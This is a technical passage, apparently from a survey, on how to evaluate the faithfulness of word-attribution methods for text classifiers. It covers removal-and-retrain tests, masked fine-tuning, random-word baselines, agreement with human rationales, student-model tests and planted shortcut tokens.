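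Damage to the text can distort the ranking of methods as well as their individual scores. Two attribution methods usually select different words, so deleting those words damages the text in different ways. A method could rank first because its deletions confuse the classifier, even if the classifier did not rely on the deleted words.

### How much of the drop comes from damage

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how damaging photographs affects an image classifier's accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant value, accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained a new network of the same design on photographs with the same share of pixels replaced, and it reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information about the label, so the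 original network failed mainly because it had never seen pictures like them.

Text classifiers have a similar problem. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, masked every word of their test texts, which left the classifier only the length to use. A classifier should then choose the most common label, but RoBERTa classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that. Pretraining for models like RoBERTa usually masks only 12% or 15% of tokens, whereas a removal test may mask all of them. Fine-tuning on complete texts can also make a network lose its ability to handle the mask token.

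Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make the objection more precise. They argue that for a single trained classifier, removing words is clearly what changed the output, but the size of the change depends on factors unrelated to what the classifier learned. In their example, BERT is trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word leaves just the mask token, which never occurred in the training data. The output for that token therefore depends largely on the network's initial weights and training settings. So does every word's importance score, which people expect to reflect what the classifier learned from data.

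Simple removal tests are still common despite the objection. *DMDIntel* (2026), for example, replaces the highest-scored tokens with whitespace and ranks methods by how much accuracy and confidence drop.

### Choosing a removal operator

One response is to look for a removal operator that does less damage. Hase and colleagues compared five operators on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, with ten training runs of each on two datasets. They removed the same random words with every operator, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the operator.

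Replacing words with the mask token or setting the network's attention mask to ignore them lowered accuracy the least. Deleting the words, as *ERASER* does, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 by up to 4.7 percentage points more than the attention mask did. Replacing embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy on the same dataset by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did.

The fifth operator averages the classifier's output over replacement words that a language model proposes. It approximates what Sarpong and Commey call the conditional value,

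$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big],$$

the average output over realistic texts that contain the remaining words $S$. In principle this avoids broken text altogether, but it was often more than ten points less accurate than the best operator. It also changes what the test measures. A language model asked to complete "a … and moving film" would probably suggest other words of praise. The output would then hardly fall, and "superb" would look unimportant even if the classifier had relied on it.

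*Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on what replaces the removed features. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* therefore recommends comparing methods only under identical perturbations. That tests all the methods in the same way, but it gives no reason to trust one perturbation's ranking over another's.

### Retraining after removal

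Hooker and colleagues proposed letting a model get used to the damage before measuring its accuracy. Their procedure, *ROAR* (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute attributions for every training and test input.
2. Replace the highest-scored features, for example the top 10%, with an uninformative value in both sets.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
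4. Repeat with larger shares, and compare the results with those for features removed at random.

They checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried information about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so an ordinary removal test would have rated a completely wrong ranking as good. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve useless features were gone. On photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random order.

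The weakness of retraining is that the new model can use cues that the original ignored. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose the original classifier relies on "great", and an attribution correctly ranks that word first. After masking "great" throughout the data, the experimenter trains a new classifier, which learns to use "liked" and is just as accurate. The unchanged accuracy makes the attribution look wrong, although it was right about the original classifier.

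Their remedy, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the attributions at every step. After masking the top 10% of words and retraining, the experimenter applies the attribution method to the *new* classifier, uses those scores to mask the next 10%, and so on. In the example, "liked" would now get a high score and be masked in the next round. On the artificial data of Hooker and colleagues, this procedure matched the correct removal order exactly. On long medical records with a lot of redundant information, the gradient beat random masking only in the recursive version.

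Madsen and colleagues applied the recursive test to eight datasets. Their score is the area between the accuracy curves for random masking and for the method, as a percentage of the area an ideal method would achieve. A negative score means the method did worse than random masking. The table gives some of the results, including those for one of the synthetic question-answering tasks known as bAbI. Madsen and colleagues did not test attention on RoBERTa because the model has many sets of attention weights and no single way to combine them.

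| Dataset and network | Attention | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews, LSTM | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| IMDB reviews, RoBERTa | – | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI sentence pairs, LSTM | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| SNLI sentence pairs, RoBERTa | – | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3, LSTM | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |
| bAbI-3, RoBERTa | – | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

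With retraining, integrated gradients ranked last for the LSTM and first for RoBERTa on sentence pairs. Retraining therefore did not establish which method is best, and damaged text cannot explain all the reversals seen in ordinary removal tests.

Recursion also moves the test further from the classifier being explained, since every step scores a newly trained one. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their test evaluates a method on a type of network, not on a particular trained model. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as indicating how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. A retrained classifier may switch to other cues, as the newsgroup classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues did without the message headers. A faithful attribution for the original classifier could then score poorly under ROAR.

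A removal test can also reward an attribution that ignores the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) construct a case with two random features in which the label equals the first. An attribution that always ranks the first feature highest, whatever the model does, gets the best possible score because removing that feature removes all information about the label. For text, a fixed dictionary of sentiment words might score well for the same reason, even though it ignores the classifier.

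Song and colleagues also blurred real attribution maps for images. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because blurred maps remove whole patches of a picture. Models retrained on bird photographs with half the pixels removed at random reached 71% accuracy, compared with 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Song and colleagues did not test text, where removing whole phrases might have a similar effect.

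The pattern of missing words can also reveal the label. Benchmarks usually compute attributions for the correct label, so a method may mask "bad" in negative reviews but leave it in positive ones. The retrained classifier can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review, which raises its accuracy and makes the attribution look less faithful than it is. Recursion helps if the next round of scores identifies the new cue, but it doesn't remove the problem entirely.

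### Training on incomplete texts in advance

A classifier trained on incomplete texts does not need retraining for each attribution method. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text, keeping a random selection of between 5% and 50% of its words. Accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 percentage points, and the differences between removal operators almost disappeared. Average accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points across six datasets.

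The new training also changed the removal scores. Anchors is a method that searches for a small set of words that almost always preserves the prediction. On sentence pairs from SNLI, its sufficiency score was better than LIME's with ordinary training (0.119 against 0.200, where lower is better) but worse with the new training (0.310 against 0.271).

Hase and colleagues also ran a search that tries many random sets of words and keeps the best. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, the search's comprehensiveness score fell from 0.558 to 0.316 under the new training. They explain that an ordinary classifier is so sensitive to unfamiliar texts that it is easier to find a set of words whose removal makes its confidence extreme.

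Madsen and colleagues extended this idea to every degree of masking. Their *masked fine-tuning* masks a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of each training batch and leaves the other half complete. For RoBERTa on 16 datasets, this did not reduce average performance on complete texts. With every word masked, the classifiers now did about as well as always choosing the most common label.

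Random masking in training may still not prepare a classifier for texts in which an attribution method has chosen the words to mask. Madsen and colleagues therefore compared the classifier's internal activations on those texts with its activations on randomly masked ones. For classifiers fine-tuned with masking, they generally found no statistically significant difference. This is reassuring, though the test may have missed a real difference.

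In Madsen and colleagues' removal test, leaving a word out did much better than the gradient methods. On SST-2, the area between its curve and the curve for random masking was 51.6%, compared with 31.8% for integrated gradients and 12.2% for the gradient. Leaving a word out had done poorly in Atanasova and colleagues' study. Madsen and colleagues attribute its success to fine-tuning the classifier on text with masked words, but they did not run the same test on classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning because they consider that test invalid.

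Much of the advantage also comes from keeping the sign of the scores. A signed method can mask the words that support a label and leave those that oppose it, which may flip the prediction. When Madsen and colleagues ignored the signs, the leave-one-out method scored 16.6% and integrated gradients 13.7%, not far above the gradient.

Training on incomplete texts changes the classifier as well as the test. A classifier that often sees reviews with "superb" missing is more likely to learn to use "moving" too, whereas one trained on complete reviews could rely on "superb" alone. The two might be equally accurate on complete reviews and still use different words. If removal scores change after the new training, the classifier may have become more reliable on incomplete texts or may be using different cues, and the scores alone don't show which. This isn't a problem if the developer puts the new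 classifier into use, as both Hase and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues intend, but it is a serious limitation for an auditor who has to explain a classifier already in use.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, leave the original classifier in place and fine-tune a copy on randomly masked inputs. They use the copy only for the removal test, and they limit how much the test removes. Let $n$ be the number of words in the text, $s$ the number of top-scored words under test, $\alpha_0$ the share of those words that the experimenter would like to remove, and $\beta$ the largest share of a text removed in fine-tuning. The test removes a random share

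$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_0,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

of the top words. For a text of 100 words with $s = 40$, $\alpha_0 = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the experimenter would like to remove 20 words, but the limit reduces this to ten. Because the fine-tuning masks are random, they carry no information about the label, unlike the masks in ROAR.

To check their F-Fidelity score, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to an attribution method's results. More noise should make an attribution worse, so the correct ranking is known. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered this ranking more accurately than earlier scores did. The ordinary removal score sometimes rated random attributions above ones that matched the known answer.

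This is good evidence that the score detects noise, but weaker evidence about comparisons between methods such as LIME and the gradient, which differ in more systematic ways. The score also describes the fine-tuned copy, which may rely on different words from the original model.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make training on incomplete inputs part of the definition of faithfulness. Their definition has two conditions:

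- **Agreement.** The attribution must predict how much an intervention, such as masking a word, changes the output. If $\hat\Delta$ is the predicted change and $\Delta$ the actual one, then $|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$ for a chosen tolerance $\xi$.
- **Validity.** The intervention must be of a kind that the model encountered in training.

When the intervention is masking one word, leaving that word out automatically satisfies the first condition, because the score is the change in output. Under the second condition, the same score would be faithful for a model trained with masks but not for one trained only on complete texts. To meet this condition, the team built Steerling-8B, a language model that learns to fill in masked tokens from the start of pretraining. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much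 computing power.

This definition avoids interpreting arbitrary outputs, but it means that no deletion test is valid for many existing classifiers. A user may still want to know which words such a classifier relied on, and ruling out deletion tests does not answer that question.

### Comparing with random words

*ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty's framework, compares the selected words with random ones, which requires no additional training. It removes both sets with the same operator, so damage that affects them equally should cancel out.

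The framework first measures how much of a prediction survives when only the selected words $r$ remain:

$$R(r) = \frac{f(r) - f(\varnothing)}{f(x) - f(\varnothing)},$$

where $f(\varnothing)$ is the output for an empty text. In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, and for an empty text it is 0.50. The retention is $(0.72 - 0.50)/(0.78 - 0.50) = 0.79$.

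A retention of 0.79 says little by itself, because other words might do equally well. The permutation test therefore draws 50 random sets with the same number of words and calculates their retention. The share of sets that the method beats is its *win rate*. The $p$-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that do at least as well}}{50 + 1}.$$

In the example, the method beats 46 of the 50 sets, a win rate of 92%, which Basu and Chakraborty describe as strong faithfulness. The $p$-value is $5/51$, or about 0.098, so the result for this one text would not be significant at the usual 5% level. Averages over many texts are more informative.

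The main experiment uses 500 texts from each of the four English datasets and keeps the top 20% of words. The replacement passages come from other texts in the same dataset, after a filter removes words that indicate a label. The table gives win rates for attention under both operators.

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1, e-SNLI | 85.2% | 74.0% |
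| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.2, IMDB | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, IMDB | 94.9% | 96.3% |

The drop for Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI is the most extreme case. On the three datasets with shorter texts, the median gap between the operators was only 1.7 percentage points. On the long IMDB reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review damages it badly.

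Comparing with random words can cancel only the damage that random and selected words share, so the two operators can still give different win rates. In a small GPT-2 experiment by Basu and Chakraborty on 100 SST-2 texts, attention had a win rate of 59.8% under deletion but 12.9% when they replaced the other words with an unknown-word token. They conclude that masking is unsuitable for this type of model and use deletion and replacement instead. They recommend reporting both results and trusting a win rate more when the two agree.

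Agreement between the two is not conclusive either, because replacement text can introduce new signals. A review reduced to "gorgeous" and "seductive" may pick up "slow" and "familiar" from another review. The filter removes only some of these words, and inserted words outnumber the original ones four to one. On e-SNLI, where the label depends on the relation between two sentences, inserted words could create a new contradiction. Basu and Chakraborty regard competing signals as part of the test, since an important word should still matter in a realistic context. But a word can be decisive in its own sentence and lose its influence in another, so a low win rate under replacement does not prove that the attribution was wrong.

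Comparison with a random baseline can also reveal methods that do worse than chance. Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, English dataset and attribution method had win rates below 50%, which Basu and Chakraborty call *anti-faithful*. Fourteen of these used the gradient and four used attention. In some short reviews, the gradient gave its highest score to the opening "a" rather than to an adjective.

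The label is too strong for many of the 18. A worthless ranking should have a win rate of about 50%, or slightly less in practice because ties do not count as wins. Several are between 47% and 50%, and only two are below 40%. The widest confidence interval Basu and Chakraborty publish for a win rate is ±5.5 percentage points, and with that margin about half of the 18 would be clearly below chance. A more convincing case comes from their tests in other languages, where attention for GPT-2 on French reviews won 15.8% of comparisons under deletion and 23.9% under replacement.

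The results don't show whether LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients would do better on the large models. Basu and Chakraborty left integrated gradients out of those tests because of how much memory it needs. They tested it and LIME on BERT, where LIME had the highest retention on SST-2 (0.617) and the gradient had the highest on IMDB (0.519, against 0.182 for LIME). The gradient was significantly better than random words on 57.4% of the IMDB reviews. On e-SNLI and two datasets of questions about passages, none of the four methods was significantly better than random words on any text.

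## Scoring attributions against human rationales

Comparing an attribution with the words that people mark as evidence doesn't require altering the classifier's input. It also suits the purpose of explanations, which is to help someone check a decision or find a fault. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) applied two gradient-based methods to language models that judged whether news articles showed signs of forced labour. The highest scores often went to structural tokens, such as the marker that opens the text. These scores may describe the models accurately, since the models need such markers to process their input, but they don't help an inspector find the passage that reports excessive overtime.

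People also seem to prefer explanations that resemble their own. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) trained one text classifier on labels alone and another on labels and human rationales. Human judges found that the second classifier's explanations better supported its decisions.

### How people marked the evidence in ERASER

*ERASER* takes most of its rationales from existing datasets, each with its own annotation instructions. In e-SNLI, annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence of a contradictory pair. For neutral pairs, they could mark words only in the second sentence. A method that highlights words in the first sentence of a neutral pair therefore loses points even if the classifier relied on them.

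Many of the original rationales were sufficient to justify the label but left out other evidence, so a method could lose points for finding evidence that nobody had marked. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive rationales for parts of three datasets. They hired two people to annotate film reviews, which took about five minutes each, and four medical professionals to annotate articles on clinical trials, which took about 31 minutes each. Crowdworkers marked evidence in the BoolQ passages. In the validation data for film reviews, the original rationales cover about 7% of the text and the exhaustive ones 19%.

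Agreement between annotators was fairly high. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.62 for BoolQ to 0.85 for FEVER, a dataset of factual claims. Some of these figures compare each annotator with a majority vote that includes that annotator, which raises them. People agree less on harder texts, so those texts have no single human rationale for an attribution to match. Brandl and Eberle had three annotators mark evidence for and against claims about climate change, and the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.36.

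### Three overlap scores

Suppose that annotators marked "how not to make a movie" as the evidence in "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie", and that a method selects "masterpiece" and "not to make a". Four of its five words are in the rationale, so its precision is 0.8. It found four of the six marked words, so its recall is 0.67. *Token F1* combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.67}{0.8 + 0.67} = 0.73.$$

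*Intersection over union* (IoU) compares whole phrases by dividing the number of words two phrases share by the number that appear in either. For "not to make a" and the marked phrase, this is $4/6 = 0.67$. *ERASER* counts anything above 0.5 as a match, so one of the method's two phrases matches, and the F1 score for phrases is also 0.67. The phrase score penalizes methods that pick out scattered words. A method that selected only the separate words "how", "make" and "movie" would also have a token F1 of 0.67, but its phrase score would be zero because each word has an IoU of $1/6$ with the marked phrase.

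For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve. A common way to calculate it is to go down the ranked list and average the precision at each marked word. If "masterpiece" comes first and the six marked words follow, the precisions are $1/2, 2/3, \ldots, 6/7$, and the average is 0.73. A random order averages 0.74, because two thirds of the words are marked. In *ERASER*, random scores get 0.014 on the long clinical articles and 0.594 on CoS-E, a set of short common-sense questions, so results from different datasets are not comparable. Kappa corrects for chance, which is why Brandl and Eberle prefer it to F1.

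### Right for reasons nobody would mark

If "masterpiece" caused XLM-RoBERTa's error on this sentence, the ranking that puts it first is faithful but scores slightly worse than a random order. A method that ranks "masterpiece" below all six marked words would then get a perfect score while misrepresenting the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg object to human-provided labels because an explanation has to work for incorrect predictions as well as correct ones, and the labels bring in people's beliefs about what the model should do.

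Testing only correct predictions does not solve this, because a classifier can predict the correct label from the wrong evidence, as the newsgroup classifier did when it relied on message headers. Even a classifier that uses sensible evidence may not use all of it. If a review contains ten phrases of praise and the classifier relies on two, a faithful attribution will have poor recall against a rationale that marks all ten.

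### The correlation between plausibility and faithfulness

Overlap with human rationales could still be a useful guide to faithfulness if the two are usually correlated. The *ERASER* results are mixed. On e-SNLI, LIME ranks first, the gradient second and attention third, both for agreement with human rationales and for comprehensiveness. On CoS-E, film reviews and MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the ranking by agreement is the reverse of the ranking by comprehensiveness.

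For individual e-SNLI texts, Basu and Chakraborty measured the IoU between the human rationale and the top 20% of words, then correlated it with the win rate against random words. They did this for attention and the gradient on GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral. The six correlations lie between −0.018 and 0.033, and none is significant.

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that faithfulness and plausibility are "orthogonal", which is stronger than their data allow. They computed each correlation on 351 to 493 texts and acknowledge that they could miss small correlations. The 95% confidence interval for the largest correlation runs from about −0.07 to 0.13. This excludes a strong linear relation between overlap and win rates, since even a correlation of 0.14 would account for only 2% of the variation in win rates.

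There may be a relation that these scores do not show. IoU is coarse on short texts. With three selected words and four marked ones, it can only be 0, 0.17, 0.40 or 0.75. GPT-2 also did about as well as guessing among the three labels, getting 31% to 34% of the pairs right with each of three prompts. There is therefore little reason to expect it to use the evidence that people mark for the correct label.

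The result also concerns texts rather than methods. For a given method and model, the attributions that look most like human rationales are not noticeably more faithful. Benchmark users need to know whether the methods with the highest average overlap are also the most faithful on average, and results from two methods on one task cannot settle that. A correlation with one faithfulness score may also not hold for another, given the disagreements that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes.

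Some studies do find a positive relation between plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports one on e-SNLI and a common-sense dataset, using GPT-4o to judge plausibility, but warns that the sample is small. In *LExT* (2025), a study of medical question answering, Llama and Gemma score well on both properties, while Phi 3.5 and Meditron score poorly on both. These studies compare free-text explanations written by different models. A more capable model may write explanations that are both more plausible and more faithful, but that doesn't imply that the more plausible of two attributions for the same model is also the more faithful.

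Models that agree more closely with human rationales do not always score higher on faithfulness. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) measured faithfulness by how well a small part of the network, called a circuit, preserves the model's behaviour. RoBERTa models agreed well with human rationales but often had weak circuits, while several BERT models showed the opposite pattern.

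Brandl and Eberle found that masking the words people had marked often reduced a model's confidence faster than masking the words with the highest attribution scores. The comparison favoured the human rationales, because Brandl and Eberle searched for the order of human-marked words that reduced confidence fastest but masked the high-scoring words in order of their scores. The result may therefore not show that human rationales are more faithful than attributions.

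### What people can do with an explanation

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation fails when users misunderstand the model's reasoning, not when they find the explanation unconvincing. Researchers can test whether users understand that reasoning by asking them to predict or change the model's output.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, ran a study with 173 crowdworkers and classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, while the BERT classifier reaches 89.8%. Human rationales would therefore be a poor standard for judging attributions, and participants had few preconceptions to confuse with what they learned about the model.

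Participants first guessed the classifier's label for a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the experience described. In 20 training reviews, they saw highlighted words and watched the output change as they typed. The 10 test reviews had no highlights, so participants had to use what they had learned.

Some groups saw highlights from LIME or integrated gradients. Others saw words highlighted according to the weights of a linear model, which Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT on 13,700 further reviews. The linear model gave the same label as BERT on 88.2% of those reviews. One of the groups that saw its highlights also saw a list of the 20 words with the largest weights for each label.

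| Help during training | Labels guessed correctly | Test predictions flipped | Drop in confidence, test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Linear model's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Linear model's weights and word list | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

None of the explanations significantly improved the guesses. Integrated gradients helped people edit while the highlights were visible, but not afterwards. The word list had the clearest lasting effect. With it, the drop in confidence was 14.3 points larger than with no explanation (95% confidence interval 8.7 to 19.9). For the linear weights alone, the difference was 5.0 points and the interval included zero.

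The list succeeded partly because it suggests words to add and applies to any review, whereas a highlight can only show which words in the current review to change. The study therefore shows that a word list for the whole classifier helped people more than local highlights did. It does not show that LIME or integrated gradients was wrong about individual reviews, and Arora and colleagues did not test a word list built from either method.

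### Student models

A study with people can include only a few dozen texts per person. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, replaced the people with *student* models that learn to imitate a *teacher*, the classifier under explanation. An attribution method's score is the gain in the student's accuracy,

$$A(\text{student trained with explanations}) - A(\text{student trained without}),$$

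where $A$ is the share of new texts on which student and teacher give the same label. The student sees explanations only in training. Otherwise a method could cheat, for example by marking the first word of every positive review and the second word of every negative one.

The teacher was a BERT classifier of film reviews, and each method marked the top 10% of words. The table gives results for two kinds of student. One was a BERT model trained on 1,000 reviews, with its attention trained to focus on the marked words. The other was an LSTM without attention, trained on 4,000 reviews to predict both the label and which words were marked.

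| Marked words | BERT student | LSTM student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 77.1% |
| Gradient, length | 91.6% | 77.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 78.1% |

Attention and integrated gradients did well with both students. For the LSTM, however, attention gained 7.0 points and random words gained 4.7, so much of the benefit came from the additional training task rather than the choice of words. Rankings from different students and training procedures agreed moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.52. Their average correlation with the two *ERASER* removal scores was 0.39. LIME came first on both removal scores but was among the least useful methods for students.

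A gain for the student does not prove that an attribution method is faithful. Pruthi and colleagues also trained students on true labels with human rationales, and accuracy with 600 reviews rose from 75.5% to 81.5%. Since the teacher is right on 93.5% of reviews, a method that marks good evidence of sentiment could help a student imitate the teacher even if the teacher relies on other words. So the student test may reward plausibility as well as faithfulness.

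Pruthi and colleagues tried the same test on 30 people. The teacher had misclassified half of the test reviews. People who had seen random words correctly guessed the teacher's label 75% of the time, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME. None of the differences was significant.

Later, *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) optimized the explanations themselves for teaching, which helped students imitate the teacher significantly better and made the explanations more like human ones. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how three other models would answer a question about a passage, given an explanation of the same model's answer to a different question. Naming the highest-scored word changed the share of exactly correct predictions by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, while quoting the highest-scored sentence raised it by 9.9 to 16.9 points.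 This suggests that single words often give too little context to be useful, at least in question answering.

The models' own step-by-step reasoning helped most, with gains of 18.4 to 24.0 points, but much of the gain was not specific to the model. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting the other models' answers. About three quarters of the gain could therefore come from information about the passage and the question. Student tests of attribution methods could include the same control by giving the student explanations from a classifier other than its teacher.

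## Scoring attributions on models whose cues are known

A low score against human rationales or in a removal test doesn't prove that an attribution method is wrong. The classifier may have relied on words that nobody marked, or handled the damaged text poorly. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares the scores that four common methods gave the word "eastwood" in one film review classified by a BERT model. The length of the gradient ranked the word highest in the text, gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names could not tell which method to believe.

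If the experimenter knows which inputs a model uses, a method that gives high scores to the others is wrong. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) used this test to find a fault in Captum, a widely used software library. They built a small network in which some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class. These inputs cannot change the predicted probabilities, so their attributions should be zero. Captum's version of DeepLIFT gave them a mean squared score of 62.9, which would have looked like a finding about the model if its cues had been unknown. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalization step applied in the wrong place, and correcting it brought the score to exactly zero.

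### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues wanted a known answer for ordinary classifiers trained on real text. Their procedure plants a *shortcut*, a rule that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task:

1. Invent tokens that do not occur in the dataset, and a rule by which they determine the label.
2. Take a random sample of the texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and set each label by the rule, whatever the text says. Adding these texts makes the dataset 20% larger.
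3. Train one network on the enlarged dataset and another of the same design on the original.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first network should be right almost every time and the second about half the time.
5. Run each attribution method on the first network and check whether the inserted tokens have the highest scores.

Bastings and colleagues used three rules. In the *single token* rule, each label has its own token, whose presence determines the label. In the *token in context* rule, the label token determines the label only if another special token is also in the text. In the *ordered pair* rule, both label tokens are present and the first one determines the label. The last two rules imitate numerical ratings in film reviews, where "3" means little alone but "3 out of 10" reveals the reviewer's verdict. For these two rules, they also inserted one of the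 tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the token would not be informative by itself.

The networks passed the check in step 4. Those trained with a shortcut classified at least 99.7% of the shortcut texts correctly, compared with 50% for those trained without one. Since only the inserted tokens carry information about the label in these texts, the networks trained with a shortcut must have used them. Training with a shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

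The check is weaker evidence when the rule involves two tokens. Every test text contains both, so a network that used only the label token would also pass. An attribution that ranked only that token highly would then describe the network correctly but receive only half the score. Testing the network on texts with one token missing would show whether it needs both.

### Which methods found the shortcut

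The score is the share of the top-k tokens that were inserted, where k is one for the single-token rule and two for the others. Bastings and colleagues tested an LSTM and BERT on short SST-2 extracts, longer IMDB reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table gives the results for film reviews.

| Network and method | SST-2: single | SST-2: context | SST-2: ordered | IMDB: single | IMDB: context | IMDB: ordered |
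|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient (length) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| BERT, gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient (average) | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
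| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

For BERT, the length of the gradient had the best score or was within 0.01 of it in all nine combinations of dataset and rule. For the LSTM, the same method usually found only one token of a pair, and on the toxicity data it found the single token 37% of the time, while the other three methods always found it. The best of those three varied with the rule. On SST-2, integrated gradients led for the token in context, and gradient times input led for the ordered pair.

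A method's success with the simplest rule did not reliably predict its success with the others. Gradient times input found the single token every time in the LSTM on all three datasets, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token in context on IMDB.

Small configuration choices changed the results as much as the choice of method did. Averaging BERT's gradient over the embedding instead of taking its length cut the precision for a single token on SST-2 from 0.99 to 0.41. Atanasova and colleagues had seen a similar gap in their removal test. Bastings and colleagues think another team found single-token shortcuts in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time because it used averaged scores.

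The results for integrated gradients depended on the reference input. With a padding token as the reference, the method found the single-token cue 79% of the time in BERT on SST-2, but its precision for the ordered pair was 0.14. With the mask token, it found the single-token cue 71% of the time, and its precision for the pair was 0.71. Using ten times as many gradient steps made little difference.

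LIME improved with more variants of the input, up to a point. On IMDB, increasing the number from 100 to 1,000 raised its precision for ordered pairs in BERT from 0.44 to 0.70, but another 2,000 added only 0.01. Replacing words with the unknown-word token worked better than replacing them with the mask token (0.88 against 0.62 for the token-in-context cue on SST-2), perhaps because the unknown-word token had appeared during BERT's fine-tuning and the mask token had not.

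Each score comes from a single training run, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance. The large gaps are harder to explain by chance, and they mean that names like "integrated gradients" or "the gradient" are too vague to identify what a benchmark has tested.

### When the known answer is the class of a sentence

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, avoid planting anything. They join sentences from different classes into a *mosaic*, for example two negative and two positive extracts in random order, and ask the method to explain the label "negative". Evidence for the label should lie in the negative sentences, and evidence against it in the others. The score is

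$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + FN}.$$

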